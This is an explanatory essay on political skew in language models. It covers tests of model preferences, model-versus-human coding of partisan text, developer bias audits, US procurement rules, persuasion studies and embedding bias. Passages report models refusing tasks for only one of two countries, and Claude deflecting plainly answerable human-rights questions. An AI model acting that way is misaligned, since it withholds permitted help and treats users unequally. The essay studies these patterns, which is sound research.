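In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models on their own writing. Each model wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics. It then saw the two in random order, without being told how they had been written, and picked the one it preferred. The share of Democratic articles chosen ranged from 52 percent for Cohere's Command R7B to 76 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4. When a neutral article was added to the choices, every model still chose the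 Democratic one more often than the neutral one.

Preferring an article is different from misreading it. Given three versions of an article, the models identified the neutral one 68 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a model can detect bias and still prefer a biased article. That may be right, but the detection test used only economic articles, written from socialist, capitalist and neutral perspectives, while the models showed their Democratic preference on political articles. The models may also have written better Democratic articles than Republican ones, and the human annotators checked only the economic articles.

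Kennedy and colleagues also asked the models which article was less biased, which is closer to what a text analyst needs. The models' choices changed less on political topics than on economic ones. This suggests that the models both favoured the Democratic articles and judged them more neutral.

### Agreement with people about television news

Other evidence suggests that models read slant about as well as trained people do. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to measure partisanship on six American stations from 2013 to 2025. It scored transcript segments of about 800 words from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral. Three trained research assistants rated 250 of the segments, and GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with their average ratings. The correlation was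 just as high for segments broadcast after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model wasn't repeating memorised judgements.

The choice of segments probably raised the correlation. Dutta and colleagues drew them evenly from across the scale, although most of what ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast scored close to 50. Correlations tend to be higher in a sample with many clear cases, because it is easier to tell Fox's *Hannity* from MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* than to rank two evening bulletins.

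### A correct ranking with a shifted zero point

One coder's scores can correlate perfectly with another's and still be skewed, because correlation does not depend on the zero point, the place on the scale where a coder puts neutral text. The five segments below are invented. Scores under 40 count as liberal and scores over 60 as conservative.

| Segment | Raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
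| 1 | 20 | 32 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 47 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| 4 | 65 | 77 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 92 | 65 |
| Average | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| Correlation with raters | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Labels that match the raters' | | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Model A has a shifted zero point, so it scores everything 12 points too far right, as a left-leaning reader might who saw mildly liberal coverage as ordinary. It ranks the segments perfectly but labels the balanced one conservative and a liberal one neutral. Model B swaps the order of the two liberal segments and of the two conservative ones, but its average and all its labels are correct. A researcher who chose between the models by correlation would pick Model A and then overstate how much of the news is conservative.

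Dutta and colleagues also used weighted Cohen's kappa, which does penalise a shift. It measures how far two readers give the same labels to the same texts, corrected for chance. It averaged 0.87 between GPT-4o and the raters and 0.88 among the raters themselves, so GPT-4o's zero point can't be far from theirs. However, they could all be off in the same direction, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their raters might share GPT's liberal bias.

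A small shift would matter for some of their findings. From 2017 to 2020, Fox News typically scored 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, which puts Fox about 25 points from neutral and MSNBC about 16. If neutral text scored 54.6 instead of 50, the two stations would be equally partisan. By contrast, MSNBC's move of 11.8 points to the left after the 2016 election would be the same wherever neutral was on the scale.

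The evidence hints at a shift about this large. Dutta and colleagues related the scores to eight features of the broadcasts, such as blaming a party or using inflammatory language. For a segment with none of these features, the predicted score is 50.4 based on GPT-4o's labels and 46.2 based on the raters', with a standard error of 2.3. The gap could be due to chance. The raters also scored pro-Republican content further right than GPT-4o did, so adopting their scale wouldn't lower every score by the same four points.

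When Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other models, the scores differed mainly in position and spread. Llama 4 Scout scored segments somewhat further left than GPT-4o did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave scores closer to the centre, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave more extreme ones. The order of the scores mostly stayed the same, and every model put Fox further from neutral than MSNBC. Earlier reports give Llama 4 and Grok a similar political lean, but only Llama moved the scores to one side, so a model's reported lean was a poor guide to how it shifted the scores.

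Shifts can also vary between the groups a researcher wants to compare. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a model's scores for Swiss members of parliament correlated at 0.963 with scores based on their votes. Yet the model placed Social Democrats too far right and generally placed Greens too far left, so the same correction would not fix both.

### Using one model as the only coder

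A researcher with a single model can be fairly confident about which of two clearly different texts is further left, and about large changes over time. The researcher needs more support for claims that depend on where the model places the centre, such as how much coverage is liberal, whether an outlet is neutral, or which of two opposed outlets is more extreme. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) shows how large the errors can be. Three models coded tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent of which opposed it. One model put the share at 27.9 percent and the other two at 43.9 percent, mostly because they labelled opposing tweets as taking no side. The models may assign strong views too rarely in general, which would look like a leftward skew to a researcher who counted only the opposing tweets.

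Telling a model to ignore party and outlet names doesn't work, so the researcher can remove them, or code a sample with and without them to see how much the labels change. Removing a name loses useful information when the name settles what an ambiguous sentence means.

Checking one model against another can miss a bias that both share. Stolwijk and colleagues had four models with several prompts judge whether YouTube comments were rational. Most combinations of model and prompt matched the human labels about 85 percent of the time. But every combination labelled more comments as rational under satirical videos than under other news videos, a difference that the human labels didn't reliably show. The models' errors also overlapped more than expected by chance, so a majority vote would have kept many of them. Choosing the combination that scored best on a standard accuracy measure didn't help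 either, and for rationality it made the bias worse.

The better check is to have people code a sample, then calculate the average difference between the model's scores and theirs separately for each party or outlet. Some differences will have causes other than political skew. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (Benoit, 2026) reports that models and experts diverged on parties' positions on decentralisation, where manifestos avoid stating unpopular views. The experts may have known what the parties left out. The human coders should also come from both left and right, because coders who share the model's politics would agree with it about what counts as neutral.

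## Should the skew be removed?

A researcher can compare a model's labels with those of human coders and correct for the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage can't do that, so companies and governments have tried to remove the skew from the models themselves. They have at least three conflicting aims: a model that declines to take sides, one that helps progressives and conservatives equally well with mirrored requests, and one whose answers match public opinion.

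Suppose 64 percent of the city's residents support the council's $19 minimum wage and 36 percent oppose it. One resident asks a chatbot whether the council was right. Another asks for a speech in favour of the rise, and a third asks for one against it.

| Aim | "Was the council right?" | The two speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to take sides | Give no verdict | Write neither |
| Treat mirrored requests alike | Give supporters and opponents the same answer | Write both equally well, or neither |
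| Match public opinion | Say "yes" about 64 times in 100 | No clear requirement |

A model that writes two equally rousing speeches takes a side in each. A model that refuses to write either treats both sides equally but helps neither speaker. A model that follows the poll takes a side whenever someone asks for a verdict, and its verdict might have to change if the relevant public were the whole state instead of the city.

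Many of the audits described earlier compare models with surveys or parties, so they use public opinion as the standard. Developers' tests are mostly based on the other two aims.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI counts five behaviours as political bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the slant of the user's question, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided account, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. Under this definition, the two residents should get their speeches, but the resident who asks for a verdict should get a survey of the arguments.

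Each topic in OpenAI's test has five questions, ranging from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. On immigration, one question includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under test, also graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, and the charged liberal ones produced more of it than the charged conservative ones.

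OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the estimate is little help in judging how ChatGPT handles politics. If only one response in 1,000 were about politics (an invented figure), 0.01 percent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

The grader applies OpenAI's own standard, so the scores can't show whether outsiders would call the answers objective. The Washington Post's test suggests they might not, since GPT-5.5, a later model, was the most one-sided of the six it covered. But the Post used different questions and scoring.

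Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to argue for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported. The test also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
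|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 percent, and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views nearly as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was far less even-handed, so a model can evidently mention both sides and still help one more than the other.

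The models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which includes an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic reports that system prompts can change the scores noticeably, so GPT-5 might have done better with one, although Gemini came first without one.

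Using Claude to grade Claude seems to have mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgement of even-handedness in 92 percent of cases, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another in 85 percent. But the text-coding experiments showed that two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the 92 percent figure suggests.

Anthropic also tries to keep Claude from taking sides. Since early 2024 it has trained Claude on written character traits by rewarding answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

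### Federal purchasing rules

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, models must prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay the cost of withdrawing its model.

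The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and includes under it concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It names no right-wing dogma. A company could follow the examples by making its model more sceptical of these ideas while leaving any right-wing slant alone. That would move the model to the right without making it more even-handed. The general wording of the second principle would forbid this, but the examples show what the government is most likely to look for.

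That December, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued guidance for agencies titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It restates the neutrality principle without mentioning diversity. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. The guidance sets no passing score, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

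In practice, the neutrality principle is closer to requiring disclosure of the skew than its removal. The order directs that vendors be allowed to satisfy the principle by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for example by publishing its system prompt, so a model could keep a declared slant and still qualify.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into contract terms. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections to the revised draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and removes the ban on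 embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

The Pentagon has kept the original language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October requires military buyers to follow the White House directives and supplies contract templates for enforcing the principles. Buyers may adapt the templates to the risks of each purchase, so vendors may meet a different definition of neutrality at each agency. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the GSA's definition could change again.

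### Influence on readers

The main reason to remove a skew is that the skew may change what people think. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans. Each participant read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. All were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

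| Summary | Average opinion | Standardised difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| Default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |

The standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual opinions. The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked GPT-4o for a slant. Fact-checking wouldn't have prevented this, because the slant was in the framing.

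The default effect is small and rather fragile. It was statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. The effect was also measured against Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia's articles on these events lean right, the default summaries might be closer to neutral than they appear. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" with frequent use. That is plausible, but each person in the experiment read only two summaries, so it can't show whether the effects add up or fade.

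Conversation may have larger effects. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, describes an experiment in early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. Afterwards, people of all political orientations were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, but had told them to include their own views. The result is a good argument against chatbots that volunteer opinions, but a weaker one against chatbots that decline to give any.

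In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, participants talked with models that had deliberately been given a liberal or conservative slant. They became more likely to adopt the model's opinions and make decisions that matched them, even when the model's politics opposed their own. An even mix of liberal and conservative chatbots wouldn't protect these users. If half the population used each kind, the average influence might be zero, but both halves would still be influenced.

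### Unequal answers

A skew can be unfair even if it persuades nobody, because some users get worse help than others. *Poli-Bias*, by Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), looks for this in international law. The researchers wrote 61 scenarios in which one country attacks or mistreats another, then swapped only the countries' names. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity and argued each side's case. A language model scored the differences between the paired answers on five scales, including loaded wording and how blame was assigned, for a total between 0 and 15.

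Long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues used invented countries and pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, as a baseline. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 points for Qwen3.5-122B. For some models, much of it came from refusing the task, or rejecting its premise, for only one of the two countries. Caution that looks neutral in a single answer can therefore turn out to favour one side when both answers are compared.

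Users' wording can also lead to unequal treatment. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions using the terms of opposing political sides, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. Politically loaded premises had a larger effect, though part of it may come from models agreeing with the premise rather than changing their position on the policy.

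Removing the average skew wouldn't solve this problem. A model whose answers lean progressive when progressives use progressive terms, and conservative when conservatives use conservative ones, could score zero on an audit. Fisher and colleagues would call this "reflective neutrality", in which a system's answers match each user's politics. They contrast it with "uniform neutrality", in which the system gives every user the same answer, but count both as approximations of neutrality.

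### Trust in a model that people think is biased

Another argument for removing the skew is legitimacy. A tool that serves people of every party needs all of them to trust it, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more users trust models prompted to be neutral.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much distrust weakens a language model's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. Each person had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

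Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who had read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring the model. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. A general notice that AI companies try to correct biases reduced persuasion less than a warning about the opposing party did.

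This is evidence about the model's reputation, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random and every participant talked to the same model with the same instructions. A perfectly balanced model would presumably also lose influence if politicians accused it of bias. Removing the skew helps only if people believe the company has done it, which is a reason to let outsiders run the tests.

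The experiment also shows that disclosure weakens a model's influence without removing it, since the model kept about 72 percent of its persuasive effect after the strongest warning. A label also weakens the influence of accurate information, because the model in this experiment was meant to correct mistakes.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues hold that perfect neutrality is impossible. Besides the problem of the political middle, they point out that nobody can fully verify whether a system is neutral, because that would require knowing either what its answers will lead to or what its designers intended. The ideal of neutrality also has political content, because it gives priority to values such as tolerance and civility. And since a language model's answers vary from run to run, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular conversation.

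These points mean that no model can be certified as perfectly neutral, but reducing a skew may still be worthwhile, and Fisher and colleagues think it is. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A tester doesn't need to locate the political centre to see that a model writes a detailed speech for one resident and three bullet points for the other.

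Mirrored requests still need one political judgement, because somebody has to decide which requests mirror each other. A speech for the wage rise and a speech against it are an obvious pair. Criticism of Christianity and criticism of Islam are a less obvious pair, because a progressive might say that Christianity is dominant in America and Islam is a minority faith. A developer that pairs them takes a position in that dispute. Publishing the pairs, as Anthropic did, at least lets critics object to particular ones.

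### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the more radical objection that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because the norms behind that training agree with progressive moral ideas. If so, researchers who complain about the lean are complaining about alignment itself, which is developers' common aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest.

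Honest answers don't always lean left, however. DiGiuseppe and Robison list six mistaken beliefs, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is more common on the right, and that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim, which is more common on the left. A model that agrees with the economists will sound progressive on tax cuts and conservative on rent control. Whether honesty moves a model's overall score left or right depends on the questions the tester chooses.

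Hagendorff's argument is stronger for harmlessness. A model trained to avoid demeaning minorities will probably disagree with some right-wing statements in a questionnaire. But people on the right also care about harm, and they often disagree with the left about who suffers it. The progressive reader of the wage story worries about workers who can't pay their rent, and the conservative reader worries about the two people who will lose their jobs at Maria Keller's diner. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle which harm matters more, so a developer who weighs only one of them has added a political judgement.

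The timing of the skew is also evidence against the argument. Most of the models in Ceron and colleagues' study already had their political pattern before post-training, which is when developers do most of their training for harmlessness. Alignment may strengthen the lean, but it can't be the whole cause. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study in which models tended to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that built them. That would be surprising if alignment had to give every model the same political position.

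A narrower version of the claim still holds. On some subjects, accuracy and basic norms of respect do favour one side's usual position, and a model that is right about those subjects will score as biased on a test that defines neutrality as an even split between the sides.

### When balance costs accuracy

Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of available evidence may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that must represent them equally may have to include worse information. They also tested how four models handled questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, which prohibits slavery, among other things. They considered a direct answer appropriate for these questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided 16.7 percent of them and gave a range of viewpoints on another 68.8 percent. GPT-4o answered 64.6 percent directly.

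OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent this by limiting where balance applies. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only on subjects with "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay accurate on every subject. The executive order includes truth-seeking as well as neutrality, and the GSA's final clause keeps the language on accuracy but drops that on partisan judgements.

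This is a sensible limit, and it answers the objection in easy cases. A model can explain that humans are warming the climate and then set out the dispute over a carbon tax. But the skew can return when developers decide what is settled. A progressive developer might treat the benefits of a higher minimum wage as established, while a conservative one might treat the job losses that way. Each developer's model would then pass that developer's own test. A whole subject also can't be marked "settled" or "open", because it can contain both kinds of question. The minimum wage's effect on employment is a question of evidence, but how to weigh higher pay for some against lost work for others is not.

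### Open contest instead of neutrality

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe offers a reason not to want neutrality even where it is possible. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and later books, Mouffe argues that reason can't eliminate political conflict, and that an apparently neutral consensus always excludes somebody. Mouffe's alternative, agonism, holds that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight openly for incompatible programmes while accepting each other's right to do so. The theory concerns parties and institutions, but it's easy to apply to chatbots. When a chatbot sets out the "reasonable" views on the minimum wage, its answer depends on a judgement about which views are reasonable, and users can't see that judgement. An openly socialist chatbot and an openly conservative one would keep the conflict visible.

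Fisher and colleagues' market of differently biased systems looks similar, but it is based on the hope that good ideas win when they compete. Mouffe doesn't expect the contest to end in agreement, so for her it would be worth having even if nobody changed their mind.

The argument from agonism works better against false claims of neutrality than in favour of the skew that models have now. Agonism needs adversaries who declare their positions, and a model's default lean is undeclared. It also needs more than one side, but most models, even Gab's Arya, lean the same way.

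A larger market might not provide a fair contest either, because whoever controls the text that models learn from, such as a government, can push many competing companies' models toward the same framing. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), researchers trained an open model further on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive. Commercial models also answered such questions more positively in Chinese than in English.

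Mouffe's argument also doesn't require separate chatbots. A single model could give two openly partisan readings of an article, which would show readers some of the conflict that a balanced summary plays down, although the model would be simulating the adversaries.

### An even-handed default with lenses on request

The companies' policies and the government's rules leave room for ideological lenses. OpenAI's definition of one-sided coverage exempts answers to users who asked for one side, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes letting users customise how ChatGPT communicates without changing the facts. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, which is close to what a lens requires. The executive order permits partisan judgements that the user prompts. The GSA's clause provides for tests of ideological content only if it is "unsolicited", and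 a researcher who tells a model to read the wage story as a conservative has solicited it.

Efforts to remove political skew could interfere with using a model to read text from a partisan viewpoint. OpenAI's test penalises a model for amplifying the political stance in a prompt, and a grader might mistake a committed partisan reading for amplification. Anthropic's trait of never sounding identifiably liberal or conservative would ruin such a reading if Claude applied it in an assigned role. Even if a policy permits partisan roles, testing is needed to find out whether training keeps a model's default behaviour separate from its behaviour in a role.

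Fisher and colleagues formally define uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model's output, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of background information, such as details about two users. The answer should be about the same in both cases. The danger is in applying this requirement to a pair of lenses, where x is the article and K and L are instructions to read it as a progressive and as a conservative. If those outputs don't differ, the method has nothing to study.

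A model can avoid fitting its views to the user's politics and still take on a political role when asked, if it distinguishes who the user is from the role the user assigns. But the two can look almost identical in a prompt. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, while "Read this as a conservative Republican" assigns a role. A developer who trains a model to ignore the first sentence may also teach it to ignore the second, unless the training includes both and rewards different behaviour for each.

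Other debiasing methods could also weaken a model's ability to read text as a partisan would. Training it to refuse political requests could remove that ability entirely. Rewarding it for acknowledging opposing views could fill its conservative reading with concessions to progressives, and the conservative and progressive readings would then become more alike. Filtering partisan writing out of the training data would be worse, because the model would have less material for predicting how a partisan reads. A correction that applies only when the model has no assigned role, such as an instruction in the default system prompt, should do the least damage.

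Azzopardi and Moshfeghi compared different models rather than one model before and after debiasing, so the narrow range of the moderate DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that moving a model towards the centre narrows its range.

Debiasing might even improve the lenses, if a model's default lean pulls it away from its assigned role. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, researchers simulated chatroom debates among agents that began with strong opinions. The agents' opinions shifted unexpectedly, especially in groups of conservatives, and the researchers suspect a hidden liberal bias. Reducing that bias could make a conservative reader more stable. But the shift could have other causes. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) presents a statistical method for separating the effect of a model's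 default stance from its general tendency to agree and from the influence of whichever agent speaks first. A model that reads one article in one step also has less opportunity to drift than an agent in a long debate.

Some evidence about single texts comes from Shu and colleagues' experiment, in which the liberal summaries shifted everyone's opinions but the conservative ones significantly shifted only those of conservative readers. The researchers suggest that the conservative prompt may have conflicted with the model's underlying representations. Compared with the default summary, however, the liberal version moved average opinion by 0.10 points and the conservative version moved it by 0.21 in the other direction. GPT-4o could evidently depart from its default in a conservative direction, and by this measure it departed further than in the liberal direction. Liberal readers' weak response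 to the conservative summaries may have had more to do with the readers than with the text.

A developer could test whether debiasing narrows the range by giving a model the same articles and the same two lenses before and after the training. If the default reading moves towards the centre while the progressive and conservative readings stay as far apart as before, and partisans still recognise them as their own, the model can still read through both lenses. Phan and colleagues' training is a good candidate for this test because the scores they report don't measure how far apart a model's partisan readings can be.

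## Where did the idea of using bias as evidence come from?

Several years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were arguing about whether to remove a model's bias or study it. The models were word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space that typically has 300 dimensions. A program such as word2vec goes through billions of words of text and adjusts the points until words used in similar contexts lie close together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up near each other because both appear near words such as "job", even if they never appear in the same sentence. The positions depend only on how people use words, so they also reflect habits such as writing about nurses mostly as women.

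### A gender direction in two dimensions

Directions in this space also have meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", so researchers can average several such steps to get a gender direction.

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, with "he" at (−1, −2), "she" at (1, 2), "man" at (−2, −1) and "woman" at (2, 3). The step from "he" to "she" is (2, 4), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (4, 4). The average of the two steps is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

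We project an occupation onto this direction by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. For "nurse", at (2, 1), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Positive numbers are on the female side and negative numbers are on the male side.

| Occupation | Position | Projection | Position without the gender part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Accountant | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |
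| Engineer | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) |

The last column shows how to remove the association. For "nurse", this means subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1). After the same calculation for each word, all three occupations project to 0. A class direction works the same way, with pairs such as "poor" and "rich". In real studies, researchers usually scale every word's position to length 1 first, so projections run from −1 to 1.

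### Remove the association or study it

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word embedding trained on Google News. The occupations closest to the "she" end included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to the "he" end included philosopher, captain and boss. Each occupation's position between "she" and "he" had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation was.

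Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that a search engine using this embedding to find computer science students could rank John's page above Mary's, even if the pages differed only in those names. They removed the gender part from words that aren't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and kept it in words that are, such as "queen". Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6 percent after it. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. They conceded that the biased version might hold useful statistics for some purposes, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

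Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used the bias in word embeddings as evidence about society. They took embeddings trained separately on text from each decade of the twentieth century, measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men, and compared the results with American census data. The average bias towards men across occupations shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the jobs rose.

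They also compared bias in the Google News embedding with employment in 2015. Women's share of an occupation accounted for 46 percent of the variation in its bias, and occupations with equal numbers of men and women showed no measurable bias. For a smaller set of occupations, crowd workers' ratings of gender stereotypes accounted for 66 percent of the variation and women's share for 41 percent. When the analysis included both, only the ratings remained statistically significant. The bias therefore seems to reflect people's stereotypes about a job more than who does it. That makes it valuable to historians, who can look up employment in 1910 but have no way to survey people from that time about their stereotypes.

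The adjectives associated with women changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, during the women's movement. Words about intelligence became more associated with women, while words about appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Garg and colleagues caution that the published writing of 1910 may not reflect what most people thought at the time.

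Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) turned this practice into a general argument in *The Geometry of Culture*. They argue that embeddings contain bias "because they accurately reflect cultural systems that are themselves rife with bias", so an analyst of culture rarely has reason to debias them. To test this accuracy, they had 398 Americans rate 59 items, such as steak, jazz and engineer, for gender, class and race, and correlated the ratings with the items' projections in four embeddings. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class and 0.17 to 0.70 for race.

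The correlation for race was highest for the embedding trained on news articles and lowest for the one trained on Google's collection of digitised books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the books include a lot of technical writing with few racial associations. An embedding can therefore be good evidence of one association and poor evidence of another, depending on the text used to train it.

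Even an accurate record of an association can be wrong about the world. Black musicians in Detroit created techno, but both the embedding and the survey put it towards the white end of the scale.

Kozlowski and colleagues also computed a liberal–conservative direction from word pairs such as "Democrat" and "Republican". "Latte" and "Prius" fell on the liberal side, and "pickup" and "Texas" on the conservative side. The direction sorted well-known politicians by party almost perfectly, although the survey didn't test this direction.

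The two camps largely agree about what embeddings contain, but they disagree about debiasing because they want to use embeddings for different things. Removing the gender association from "nurse" makes sense in a search engine, but it would have destroyed Garg and colleagues' data. Researchers still use the bias as evidence. *Sexist textbooks*, for example, applies word embeddings, among other methods, to 1,255 books from 34 countries.

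### Models trained on partisans' tweets

A language model can complete sentences, so a researcher can ask it about almost any subject. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) used this to study American partisans. They counted Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democrats. They then trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on 4.7 million tweets from the Democrats and another on 4.7 million from the Republicans.

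The Democratic model's most likely next word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "hero", with a probability of 10.4 percent. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0 percent, though "hero" came third.

Jiang and colleagues systematically tested the models on 30 people and groups rated in a national survey that began the day their tweet collection ended. They had each model complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. They predicted that the party whose model had the higher average score would also give the higher rating in the survey. They compared this method with simpler ones, including searching for tweets that mentioned the name and prompting the larger GPT-3 with a persona, "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think".

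| Method | Correct predictions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 further trained on the tweets, best wording | 29.2 (average of five runs) |
| GPT-2 trained on the tweets alone, best wording | 27.2 (average of five runs) |
| Searching the tweets by surname | 28 |
| GPT-3 with a persona prompt, best wording | 28 |
| GPT-3 with a persona prompt, three other wordings | 25 |
| Always answering "Democrats" | 21 |

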